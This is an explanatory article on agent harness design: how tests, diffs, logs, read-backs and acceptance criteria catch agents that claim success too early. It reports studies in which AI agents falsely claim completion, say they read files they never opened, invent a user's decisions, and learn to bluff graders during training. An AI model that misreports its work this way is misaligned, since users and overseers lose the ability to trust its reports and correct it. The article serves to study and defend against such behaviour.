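# Harness design for AI agents: how tests, diffs, logs and alerts affect whether an agent claims success too early

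## What a harness is and how an early claim of success arises

A harness is the software around a language model that lets the model carry out tasks, and harness design is the work of building that software. A model on its own only writes text (*Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, 2026). To edit a file or issue a refund, it needs the harness to read that text, run the command in it and return the output. A model that calls tools and reads their results in this way, until it or the harness ends the run, is an agent. Claude Code and Codex CLI, the coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, are both harnesses.

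Most runs end with the agent saying the job is done, and it can be wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, describes an airline agent that tells a customer a $686 refund has gone to their card when the database has no record of it. Nothing crashes and no error appears, and the customer leaves satisfied but never receives the money. Some harnesses pass the agent's claim straight to the user, while others check the database first.

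De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, requires four things of an agent harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; tools that let the model see and change something outside itself; management of what the model reads; and at least one control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Software testers and benchmark builders also use "harness" for a program that runs code or a model against set tasks and grades the result afterwards, whereas an agent harness acts during the work. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes when validation runs and when execution may stop among the decisions in a harness, and those two matter most for early claims of success.

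### The agent loop

The documentation for the Agent SDK, Anthropic's kit for building its coding agent into other programs, describes a small job from start to finish. The user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a file that handles logins. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes much the same sequence for OpenAI's Codex.

1. **Prompt.** The harness assembles the text that the model will read: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the working directory, any earlier conversation and the user's request. The choice of tools already limits what the agent can verify. Without a way to query the database, even a careful agent cannot confirm a refund.
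2. **Tool call.** The model responds with text, with a request to run a tool, or with both. Here it requests a run of the test suite. The harness decides whether the call goes ahead, and it can block the call, alter it or hold it until a person approves.
3. **Result.** The harness runs the command and adds the output to what the model reads next, in this case three test failures. It controls how much of the output the model sees and in what words. If it has blocked the call, the model gets a rejection message in place of a result.
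4. **Next call.** The model reads two files, edits one and runs the tests again, and all three pass. The history grows with every call. When it nears the limit of the context window, the most text a model can take in at once, the harness replaces older parts with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive this, which is awkward if the conditions for "done" stood only in the first message. The harness can also cap the number of turns or the cost.
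5. **Final message.** The model writes "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." It requests no tool, and the loop ends.

The loop ends in step 5 because the agent's message contains only text and no tool call. Bolin notes that such a message may also be a question for the user. The SDK labels a normal ending "success" to distinguish it from a run that hit a limit or an error, and a builder could easily mistake that label for a verdict on the work. If the agent had skipped the second test run and written the same sentence, the basic loop would have ended the same way, with the same label.

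The SDK lets builders add their own code for the harness to run when the agent finishes. That code can serve as a completion gate, a check that must pass before the harness accepts a claim of success.

### Report, record and state

When the loop ends, people can easily confuse three things: the agent's report, the record and the state. The report is the agent's account of the work, usually its final message. The record is the sequence of tool calls and results. A good harness keeps it in an event log, a lasting file written by the harness rather than the agent. The state is the resulting condition of the files, database or web page.

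Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly distinguishes the transcript of a run from its outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. The transcript, as Anthropic defines it, includes the agent's own words, so it covers both report and record. Salesforce gives the example of a refund, which someone would verify by opening the billing system rather than rereading the chat.

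The record is better evidence of the state than the report is, but it is not proof. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) describes an archive system with one set of numbers for documents and another for page scans. When an agent passed a document number where a scan number belonged, the system typically returned a normal success code and a scan of an unrelated item. The log of that call would look normal. This is why it is useful to do a read-back, which means checking the stored result of an action afterward to confirm that it had the intended effect.

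Setting the agent's claim against the state gives four outcomes, shown here for a refund.

| | The state shows the task complete | The state shows it incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent claims success** | True success: the refund exists and the agent says so | False success: the agent says the refund exists and the database holds none |
| **The agent claims no success** | Unclaimed success: the refund exists, but the agent says it failed or never reports | Honest failure: no refund exists and the agent says so |

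Filling in such a table requires collecting the agent's claim and the verdict separately. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated robot tasks. The agent calls a function named "done" when it judges the work finished, and a hidden program inspects the scene without telling the agent the result. Real final messages don't always fit the table's four boxes. Advani sorted the closing messages of failed runs by their wording and left about a fifth as ambiguous.

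An agent that fails to recognise a finished job wastes work and may go on to disturb what it has done. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), one model reached the goal in 399 simulated household-style episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them. Mostly it went on moving around.

False success occurs when an agent reports success but the resulting state doesn't match the report. An agent overclaims when it reports an action, or a degree of completeness, that the record of its own tool calls contradicts. This definition of overclaiming follows *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), which applies it regardless of whether the task succeeded or what the agent intended.

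A false claim of success and a made-up action can each occur without the other. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked an agent to repair a program that reported missing database tables. The agent added calls to create the tables and said the tables would now exist in time. It had made the edit, but its claim of success was false. The routine it relied on discarded every command it received because each one began with a comment, so the user saw the same errors after a restart.

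Conversely, an agent can repair a program correctly and still overclaim, for example by reporting that it ran the full test suite when its log shows that it ran only one test file. Checking the finished program would not reveal this, but comparing the report with the log would.

The two often occur together. In an example from an annotation guide in *HINTBench* (2026), an email tool returns a failure and the agent tells the user that the email was sent.

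### Three running cases

Three invented jobs make these distinctions concrete.

In the first case, a coding agent has to fix a refund endpoint, the part of a shop's web service that other programs call to return money to a customer. Partial refunds have not been arriving. The agent edits the code, runs the tests, sees them pass and reports the endpoint fixed. But the tests use a stand-in for the payment provider that accepts every request, and the real provider rejects the new requests because the amount is in the wrong unit. A harness that checks only the test result misses this error. A read-back reveals it by requesting a partial refund in the provider's trial environment, then looking for the refund there and in the shop's database. The person who sets the task can require this read-back in the acceptance criteria, which are checkable statements, written before the work, that must hold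 for the task to count as done. A diff, the line-by-line list of what changed between two versions of a project, can show other things, such as whether the agent edited the tests as well as the code.

In the second, an agent has to produce a ten-slide deck for a quarterly review. It builds the deck with a script, and the tool confirms that it saved the file. The file contains ten slides with all the requested text, but the last two lines on slide seven run off the bottom edge. A harness that only counts slides and searches for the required phrases will pass this deck. A person, or an evaluator (a second agent whose only job is to judge the first agent's work), can catch the fault by looking at an image of slide seven. If the program that makes the images fails to start, the harness should record the result as "not checked", separate from both pass and fail.

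In the third job, an agent reads twelve sources every Monday, including a regulator's news page, and writes a two-page research brief. One week the regulator redesigns its site. The page still loads, but the program that extracts the news items finds none and returns an empty list. This is a silent failure, a step that goes wrong without raising an error. The agent writes a fluent brief from the other eleven sources and says that the regulator published nothing that week.

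Comparing the number of items from each source with the numbers from earlier weeks would reveal the error, because it would show zero items where eight is normal. This count is one measure of source health, which covers whether the harness can reach and parse a source, whether the material is current, and whether the amount is plausible. Measuring source health doesn't help if the Monday job never starts, so the job also needs a heartbeat, a signal that it sends when it finishes and whose absence triggers an alert.

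A builder can deliberately cause any of these errors in an afternoon, for example by feeding the extraction program an empty page. Doing this to see whether the harness reports the error is called fault injection.

### Why the same model can look honest in one harness and dishonest in another

An agent bases its report on the evidence the harness gives it, and two harnesses can give the same model quite different evidence. Jeffries tested this. A search tool in the archive fetched at most 20 documents and printed "Found 20 document(s)" for a year in which 4,772 matched. Three models received results like this one, both in the original wording and in a fuller wording that stated what was missing. With the fuller wording, unsupported claims fell sharply for three of the four kinds of omission, even though the underlying results were identical. Anyone who saw only the answers might have called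 the same model careless in one harness and reliable in the other. Some of the fuller wordings also told the model how to treat the missing information, so disclosure alone may not explain the whole effect. In the research brief, the corresponding fix is to replace an empty list with a line stating that the extraction program found no items on a page that normally has eight.

Agents also contradict evidence they have seen, so missing evidence only partly explains early claims of success. In the fourth kind of omission that Jeffries studied, agents kept presenting document numbers as scan numbers even when a label named the numbering system. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found that models falsely claimed success in a substantial share of responses even though the failure was explicitly visible to them. The agents that Smyth and colleagues tested often claimed to have reviewed every file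 when their own tool calls showed they had not.

The causes are less settled. Smyth and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that training rewards work that looks complete and does not reliably distinguish it from work that is complete. An engineer at Anthropic who built harnesses for long coding jobs describes two habits. First, some models begin to wrap up as they approach what they take to be the limit of their context window. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this strongly, but Opus 4.5, which replaced it in those experiments, largely did not, so this habit at least varies with the model. Second, agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it, even when a person would find it plainly mediocre. In one run, a single agent built a program for making video games that looked right when the engineer opened it, but none of the characters on the screen responded to the controls.

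More complete tool output will not stop an agent from claiming success too early if the agent disregards what it reads. De Macedo calls a polite instruction not to report false successes the weakest control, and that seems right when the agent already has evidence that contradicts its claim. The harness itself has to check the claim against that evidence.

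## How often agents report success falsely

Published rates of false reporting run from under 2% to over 80%, and most of that spread comes from what each study counts. Some researchers divide by failed runs, some by reviews that the agent left incomplete, and some by all sessions, including those where nothing went wrong. The tasks also differ, with the high figures coming from benchmarks and the lowest from everyday coding. Builders can't assume that any of these rates applies to their own agent. The studies are more useful for showing where false reports are common and which methods of detecting them work badly.

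### Customer service and personal apps

Advani analysed runs that others had already recorded. The larger set has 9,876 runs from eight families of models on tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation in which a language model plays the customer. The agent uses tools to change flight bookings, shop orders or phone accounts. At the end, a program compares the resulting state with what the task required. The state was wrong in 1,730 runs.

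Advani separated false successes from honest failures among these by the wording of the agent's last message. Phrases such as "successfully" and "all set" counted as claims of success. "I cannot", or an offer to transfer the customer to a human, counted as an admission of failure. A run was a false success if the message contained only claims, an honest failure if it contained only admissions, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous runs. Matching phrases is crude, but a manual check of 200 runs from the first two groups agreed with the label in 91.5% of cases.

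False success made up 45 to 48% of the failures in the airline and retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. Most runs succeeded, so false success occurred in about 10% of all airline and retail runs, and about 6% of runs across the whole set.

The telecom figure may reflect the fact that the simulated customer in those tasks can also check and change the state, so a false claim might be contradicted quickly. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis. Telecom is the only domain of this kind, it contains just 15 false successes, and it differs from the other two domains in other ways too.

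The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by model. It was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Advani read that reasoning and found arguments for why the requested action should have worked, when checking the database would have settled the question, so longer reasoning doesn't prevent false success if the agent uses it this way.

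The second set comes from AppWorld, in which coding agents handle email, payments, music and shopping for an invented person. The agent writes "success" or "fail" into a status field when it stops, so Advani didn't have to interpret any wording. Separate tests inspect the database to check whether the task succeeded. The agent had written "success" in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs with a stated status.

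That percentage covers only part of AppWorld, and the models, which include GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old by now. The recordings include four agent designs. Advani left out two of them because they wrote "success" every time they finished, whether or not the task had succeeded, which makes their status field useless to a harness. From the paper's counts for the other two, we can also calculate how often a claim of success was false, which is closer to what a builder wants to know. Those designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims, or about seven in ten, were false.

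### Judges and word counts

A common way to monitor agents is to have another language model read the transcript and judge whether the task is complete. Advani tested five such judges on 295 tau2-bench runs, using several prompts, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gives 1.0.

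The best result from any judge was 0.64, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's last message from the transcript. Sonnet reached 0.63 when given the full task specification, including the list of expected actions. A checklist of things to verify didn't help either.

The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of success. On a completion scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with confident wording 0.27 to 0.36 points higher than runs in which the agent admitted failure. Confident wording is a poor guide to false success in particular, because an agent that fails without noticing writes much the same closing message as one that succeeds.

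Much simpler classifiers did better than the judges, scoring about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. They count words and pairs of words, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn from graded runs which of them go with false success. Classifiers that saw everything except the closing message did almost as well, so that message was not their only clue. Unlike the judges, the classifiers also had thousands of graded examples from the same benchmark.

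The classifiers don't transfer well to other kinds of work. When they were trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, their scores fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier recovered to between 0.79 and 0.83. A builder who wants a classifier therefore has to collect runs first and grade them by checking the state in some other way.

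Two of the paper's comparisons make the classifiers look better than they are. In the first, Advani reports that if staff read the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier catches 72% of false successes and the best judge catches 13%. But the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs the classifier ranked and about 45% of the runs the judge ranked. When nearly half of all runs are false successes, reading 10% of the runs can catch at most about 22% of the false successes. The classifier does rank runs better (it also scored about 0.83 on the judges' own set), but the practical gap is much smaller than 72% versus 13%.

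The second is the AppWorld result, where a classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. Every run in that comparison had failed. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task, so the right answer was always no, and a judge that gave this answer with the same confidence each time would score exactly 0.5. The 0.95 measures how well a list of the agent's calls predicts which failed runs the agent marked as successes, which a harness can read in the status field. It doesn't measure how well the classifier separates real successes from false ones, which is what a harness needs.

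Advani recommends using the classifiers to choose which runs a person should review, and checking the state directly when more is at stake. That seems right, because even at the 10% setting, half of the runs the classifier flagged were false alarms.

### Reviews of files the agent never opened

A false success is easy to establish when there is a database to query, but a written review of a codebase leaves nothing comparable to check. Smyth and colleagues therefore measured only whether the agent opened the files that the user had asked it to review, and what it then said about whether it had opened them.

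Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, has five scenarios:

- a security audit of a billing service, with 100 files
- a review of cloud infrastructure settings, also with 100 files
- a decision on whether to release a payments service, with 221 files
- a check of 240 mathematical proofs
- a planning brief for a software team, drawn from 519 documents

In each task, the agent writes a one-page brief and describes the scope of its review. The prompts contain no pressure to cheat, and the tools all work. The files fit into the context window of every proprietary model in the study, so those models did not skip files for lack of room.

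Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. Eight were proprietary models run in their makers' own coding tools. The other four were open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and were run in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code-review scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

A file counted as touched if any tool's output contained at least one line that appears in no other file. A single search result was enough, and reading by subagents, the helpers that a main agent can start, also counted. Even under this very lenient rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

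A language model then sorted the reports from those incomplete runs. Its task was easier than that of Advani's judges, because the harness gave it a list of the files the agent had touched and it only had to decide what the report claimed about coverage. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgment eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91% of runs. This shows that the judge was consistent, but it could still have made the same mistake each time.

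To see whether the gaps mattered, the team had also planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm with its response switched off.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
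| Left files untouched and claimed full coverage | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs and about 55% of all runs.

Some claims were far from true. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. Other claims were literally true but misleading. GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but it had never looked inside 85 of them.

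The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5's reports on incomplete runs always either disclosed the gap in coverage or denied it. Grok-4.6's reports rarely contained a false claim, but they didn't mention the gap in 54 of its 82 incomplete runs. A harness that only searches reports for false statements would miss most of Grok-4.6's misleading reports.

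Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. They missed defects because they hadn't read the material, not because they made the claim. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. The false claim does its harm afterward, by removing the user's reason to look again.

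The agents that admitted gaps missed the most defects, 76.8%. An honest report can therefore accompany very poor work, though the user at least knows that somebody still has to read the rest. The figure doesn't show that honesty makes reviews worse, because many of those runs came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to find. The same mixing of easy and hard scenarios affects the other percentages in the table and the 1.8-times figure.

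Even among runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. An agent can also miss a defect in text it has read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof. In the runs that approved it, the model restated the bad step in its correct form and said it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised the proof and reconstructed it from memory, although the team treats this as an interpretation.

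Dividing the work among subagents improves coverage. In a further experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, the instructions required subagents in half the runs and forbade them in the other half. With subagents, the agents touched 97.3% of files on average, compared with 86.9% without them, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, compared with 49.9%. Incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600.

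With subagents, misleading reports fell from 276 to 183 out of 600 runs, but their share of the reviews that remained incomplete rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. This rise doesn't prove that delegation makes an agent less honest, because the reviews that stay incomplete even with subagents may differ from the others. The results suggest that a builder who adds subagents should expect fewer gaps, but shouldn't expect the agent to mention the ones that are left.

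These rates all come from deliberately demanding tasks. Smyth and colleagues used large collections with scattered defects partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly on Claude Opus, which may bias the results against Anthropic's models. The 67.9% and 80.4% rates are for long, tedious reviews, and an agent that fixes one function in one file may do much better.

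### Everyday coding sessions and system cards

Field studies avoid this problem because real users choose the tasks. Smyth and colleagues cite *How coding agents fail their users* (Tang and colleagues, 2026), a field study of 20,574 coding sessions. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment that Tang and colleagues found between developers and agents. Because this is a share of episodes, a developer can't tell from it how many sessions will contain a false report.

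*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026), from the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from Transluce's own work. It looked for "overselling", meaning leading the user to believe that the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly verified than the transcript supports. In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained a severe case.

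A case counts as severe only if the agent misled the user blatantly and persistently, or if the consequences were serious, such as untested code going live. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a decision each time, saved the decisions to a file that other agents would rely on, and presented them as the user's own. The user asked where the answers had come from. In a milder case, not counted in the 1.8%, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login it couldn't get past.

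The 1.8% probably understates the problem. To avoid false alarms, the team used a second model to challenge every severe verdict and counted a case only if the transcript alone could prove it. Omissions were difficult to catch, because finding one means checking a whole transcript for something that isn't there, and they made up more than a third of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench. The judge was again a language model reading transcripts, the method that did badly in Advani's tests, although this one had far more detailed instructions and had to match each claim to specific tool output. The team compared its verdicts with a small set of human-labelled transcripts, but often couldn't inspect the software itself.

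The 1.8% and the 55% from OverclaimBench are compatible because they measure different things. The 1.8% is the share of ordinary sessions with a severe and provable case of false reporting, and the 55% is the share of long reviews with any misleading account of coverage.

AI developers have begun to look for the same behaviour in their own models. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models for "false completion claims" in their system cards (the safety reports that accompany a new model). In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues quote no rates from these cards, so their account doesn't show how large the problem is.

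Even with rates, a builder should be careful with such scores. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), writes that the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led him to expect much better behaviour than he saw. He finds misreporting most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, which shifts with every new model. A developer that tests each model on the same tasks could therefore record steady progress while people who give the newest model tasks near its limit notice little change.

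### Explanations from training

The earliest explanation from a developer concerns o3, a 2025 OpenAI model that made false claims about its own actions. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI attributed these claims to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Graders are the programs or models that score a model's attempts during training.

A reader of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong argues that training can favour doing the work over appearing to do it only if the grader can tell the two apart. On tasks that are hard to check, it can't, so the model learns to appear to do the work, which is easier. Another reader had built a small demonstration, a word game in which pairs of words must form common phrases. The model learned to fool its grader by insisting that its phrases were very common, even when they weren't. An easily fooled grader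 is evidently enough to teach a model to bluff, though a toy game can't show that commercial agents learned it the same way.

Greenblatt calls this behavior "apparent-success-seeking" and describes examples mostly from his work with Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks with loose specifications, the agent skipped the trickier parts and then wrote a long list of what it had done. In one case, he asked the agent to convert a program to a different method of running tasks concurrently. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones and skipped the testing. The existing tests passed because the code they exercised hadn't changed. The agent described the result as an "additive approach".

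When Greenblatt asked the agent whether it had really done the conversion, it said no. He reports that agents usually answer honestly at once when asked directly whether they followed all the instructions, so they often have this information but leave it out of their reports. A harness could ask the question automatically, but Greenblatt gives no figure for how often the answer is correct. He also describes agents inventing excuses when another agent confronts them.

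In Redwood Research's essay, Greenblatt suspects that this behavior comes from habits that earned good scores in training rather than from a deliberate plan to deceive, and he blames poor grading of tasks that are hard to check. His evidence is personal experience, and he says his tasks are unusually long and difficult. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who works at an AI company objected that current models don't strategically cover up their mistakes and generally admit them when asked. Greenblatt agreed that they generally admit mistakes when asked, but was less sure that they don't strategically cover them up. The disagreement matters little for a harness builder, because the user gets the same misleading report either way.

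Smyth and colleagues also consider an alternative explanation in which the graders were never fooled. If the training tasks were short enough that the model always did the work it reported, "do the work" and "report the work as done" would have earned the same reward every time, and training would not have taught the model which one was wanted. The difference would appear only later, on a job so long or tedious that doing the work took much more effort. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that fits its training but departs from the intended one in new situations.

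If either explanation is right, false reports should become more common as the work gets harder, but the evidence is mixed. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that cheating was concentrated in its hardest tasks. In Advani's AppWorld data, however, false success fell from 88.2% of failures on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. Those data come from older models and the percentages don't show how often the agents failed, so this isn't a clean test.

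To fix the problem seen in o3, OpenAI trained later models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came after that change, yet they were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. This doesn't settle the question either, because other graders may have gone on rewarding reports that looked complete, or the models may have learned to be honest about impossible tasks but not about tasks that were possible but tedious.

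Training records would help distinguish between the two explanations. Attempts that earned a high score even though the agent's report contradicted its own tool calls should be common in the records if graders were fooled, and rare if the rival explanation is right. Developers hold these records and could search them for such attempts with the kind of comparison that OverclaimBench makes.

Researchers could test the two explanations by training two copies of one model on the same long tasks, with one grader seeing only the final report and the other seeing the full record of tool calls. If fooled graders are the cause, the copy graded on its report alone should overclaim much more. They could then train two more copies with the better-informed grader, one on short tasks and one on long ones. If the rival explanation is right, the copy trained on short tasks should still overclaim when later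 given a long one. Smyth and colleagues tested neither prediction, and both causes could be at work in the same model.

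## Setting the conditions for done

"Fix partial refunds" is clear to a colleague, but an agent can take it to mean "make the tests pass". The agent in the refund case made the tests pass, but no refund arrived. Acceptance criteria prevent this by stating, before work starts, what someone will check and what they should find.

### Five criteria for the refund endpoint

The criteria should cover the places where a working refund would leave a record and the things a careless fix might break. A partial refund leaves records at the payment provider and in the shop's database. A careless fix might break full refunds, or make the opposite unit error and refund customers too much. The table assumes two $40 orders, A and B, in the provider's trial environment.

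| Criterion | What settles it | Pass | Fail | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A partial refund reaches the provider | Request a $12.50 refund on order A, then look it up at the provider | The provider holds one refund of $12.50 | No refund, or a different amount | The trial environment doesn't respond |
| 2. The shop records the same refund | Query the shop's database for refunds on order A | One row, $12.50, with the provider's refund number | No row, several rows or a mismatch | The query doesn't run, or criterion 1 produced no refund |
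| 3. Nobody gets back more than they paid | Request another $30 on order A, then look in both places | The endpoint refuses, and neither place shows a new refund | The endpoint accepts, or a new refund appears | Either place is unreadable, or criterion 1 produced no refund |
| 4. Full refunds still work | Refund all of order B, then look in both places | Both show $40 | Either shows nothing or another amount | Either place is unreadable |
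| 5. The old tests pass, unaltered | Run the full test suite and take a diff of the test files | Every test runs and passes, and no old test file has changed | A test fails, or an old test file has changed | The suite doesn't start, or it skips a test |

The exact amounts matter because "Refunds work correctly" would leave the agent to decide what "correct" means after seeing its own code. An agent can draft the list, since it can read the code faster than a person, but somebody should approve the list before the work begins.

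The harness should run these commands itself and keep the output. If the agent runs them and describes the result, the user still has to trust the agent's report.

### Why "not checked" needs its own verdict

Suppose the provider's trial environment is down. A harness with only two verdicts must mark criteria 1 to 4 as passed or failed. If it marks them passed, it may accept a broken endpoint, because the test suite uses a stand-in provider that accepts everything. If it marks them failed, the agent will look for a fault in code that may be fine, and may break it.

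With "not checked" as a third verdict, the completion gate can follow a simple rule and accept the work only when every criterion has passed. "Not checked" blocks acceptance just as "fail" does, but it means the check needs repair, not the code. If the trial environment stays down all week, the shop's owner may decide to accept the work anyway. That is a reasonable choice for a person to make, provided the report names the unchecked criteria near the top. Otherwise, readers who see only "tests pass" will assume that someone checked the refunds too.

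Software projects have long had rules like this. OpenStack, an open-source project for running cloud servers, tells its reviewers not to accept new tests that haven't run, whether because of a setting or because the suite skipped them.

Vercel's *Verification Gates*, a lesson in a course on building coding agents, tells the agent to list in its final message what it ran, what the harness blocked and what wasn't available. Instead of writing "I fixed the bug", for example, the agent should name the line it changed, say that the type checker passed, and add that it couldn't run the tests because it lacked permission. This is a good format for a report, but despite its title, the lesson only adds instructions to the prompt. The agent can ignore them, so the format can't replace a gate that the harness runs.

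### Anthropic's harness of November 2025

Five criteria are enough for one endpoint, but a job that takes days needs a list that persists across many sessions, because each session starts with no memory of the one before. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness for such jobs, using a copy of claude.ai, the company's chat website, as its example.

When given only a short request, the agent tended to attempt the whole application at once. It often ran out of context halfway, leaving the next session to guess what the half-written code was for. Later in a project, a new session would see that some features worked and declare the job done. Agents also marked features complete without testing them properly, left bugs behind, and lost time working out how to start the application. The harness deals with these failures.

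1. An initializer session runs once, with its own prompt. It writes a script that starts the application, so that later sessions don't have to work out how. It also creates a progress file and makes a first commit, or saved version, in git, the version-control system.
2. The initializer expands the request into a list of over 200 features. Each entry has a description, steps for testing it, and a field called "passes" that starts as false. One entry covers the "New Chat" button and has five steps, ending with a check that the new conversation appears in the sidebar. A later session that finds a half-built application can now see how much is missing, which answers the habit of declaring the job done too soon.
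3. Each later session reads the progress file, the git history and the feature list. Before it writes any code, it starts the application and tries a basic conversation, to catch bugs that the previous session left.
4. The session picks the most important unfinished feature and works on nothing else. This keeps the agent from attempting everything at once.
5. The agent tests the feature from end to end in a browser, clicking and typing as a user would. Only then may it change "passes" to true. Before Anthropic told it to do this, Claude often ran some tests on the code or sent a request to the server, and failed to notice that the feature didn't work for a user.
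6. The agent commits its code and adds a summary to the progress file. The next session can see what happened and, if a change was bad, go back to a version that worked.

The initializer and the later sessions use the same model and the same tools, and only the first prompt differs.

The prompt forbids the coding agent to change anything in the feature list except the "passes" field. Otherwise, the agent could complete the list by deleting or rewording entries. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, after finding that the model was less likely to overwrite it than a file of ordinary notes. But the format doesn't prevent a destructive edit, as Prabaker and Wilson, two Anthropic employees, point out in their talk *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026). A short script can undo such an edit by comparing the file before and after each session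 and restoring it if anything but a "passes" field has changed.

In the same talk, Wilson said that the initializer could write hundreds of features into a list like this, committing later sessions to the initializer's design mistakes. In a later harness, Anthropic had a builder and an evaluator negotiate the criteria for each piece of work shortly before it began.

Nobody has published measurements of how much each part of the November harness helps. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) notes that Anthropic described large improvements but gave no figures, and that the company was writing about its own product. Anthropic says it tuned the design for web applications. The harness is best read as an account of what experienced engineers saw go wrong and how they responded.

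### When the worker sets its own marks

In the November harness, the agent that builds a feature also decides whether it passes. The browser test gives the agent more information for that decision, but Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through its testing tool, and Anthropic found that features relying on those boxes tended to have more bugs. Those features should have been marked "not checked", but the feature list allows only true or false, so the agent has to choose one for something it can't see.

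*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (Bouzenia, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) measures how far an agent's verdict on its own work can be from the truth. In each of the 35 tasks, an agent must install a program-analysis tool, such as a fuzzer, and run it on an open-source project. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it crash. The task counts as done only if the tool has produced results about that project.

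The team recorded two success rates. Self-validated success means the agent stopped and claimed to have finished. For verified success, a researcher also reran the agent's setup and compared the output with a reference the team had prepared by hand.

Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple general-purpose coding agent, decides for itself when to stop, while AnalysisAgent, which the team designed, can stop only after its claim to be done passes a check.

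| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent, self-validated | Mini-SWE-Agent, verified | AnalysisAgent, self-validated | AnalysisAgent, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 100% | 9% | 77% | 54% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 20% | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 57% | 94% | 91% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 87% | 63% | 97% | 94% |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, Mini-SWE-Agent claimed success on every task in all three runs. In the run the researcher verified, about 15 of the 35 claims were false.

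The agents that judged their own work often stopped when they saw signs of progress, before reaching the goal. Some ran a command that printed the tool's version number and took this as success. Others ran the tool on a toy example, or built the project without analysing it. All of these would satisfy a loose criterion such as "the tool is installed and runs".

AnalysisAgent's check requires evidence that the agent met the actual goal. When the agent says it is done, the harness collects a summary of the commands that worked and failed, the latest output, and the locations of the result files. A separate call to the same model judges this evidence without seeing the agent's reasoning. The model must confirm that the tool ran on the right project and produced the expected kind of results, which it compares with an example based on the tool's documentation. If it rejects the claim, the agent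 gets the reason and goes back to work.

AnalysisAgent also works in fixed stages and shortens long logs before the model reads them, so its better results can't be attributed to the check alone. Bouzenia and colleagues therefore removed one feature at a time, using DeepSeek-V3.2. Verified success was 89% with the full agent, 69% without the check, 60% without the stages and 51% when the model had to read the raw logs. Agents evidently need logs they can read as well as a check on the evidence they submit.

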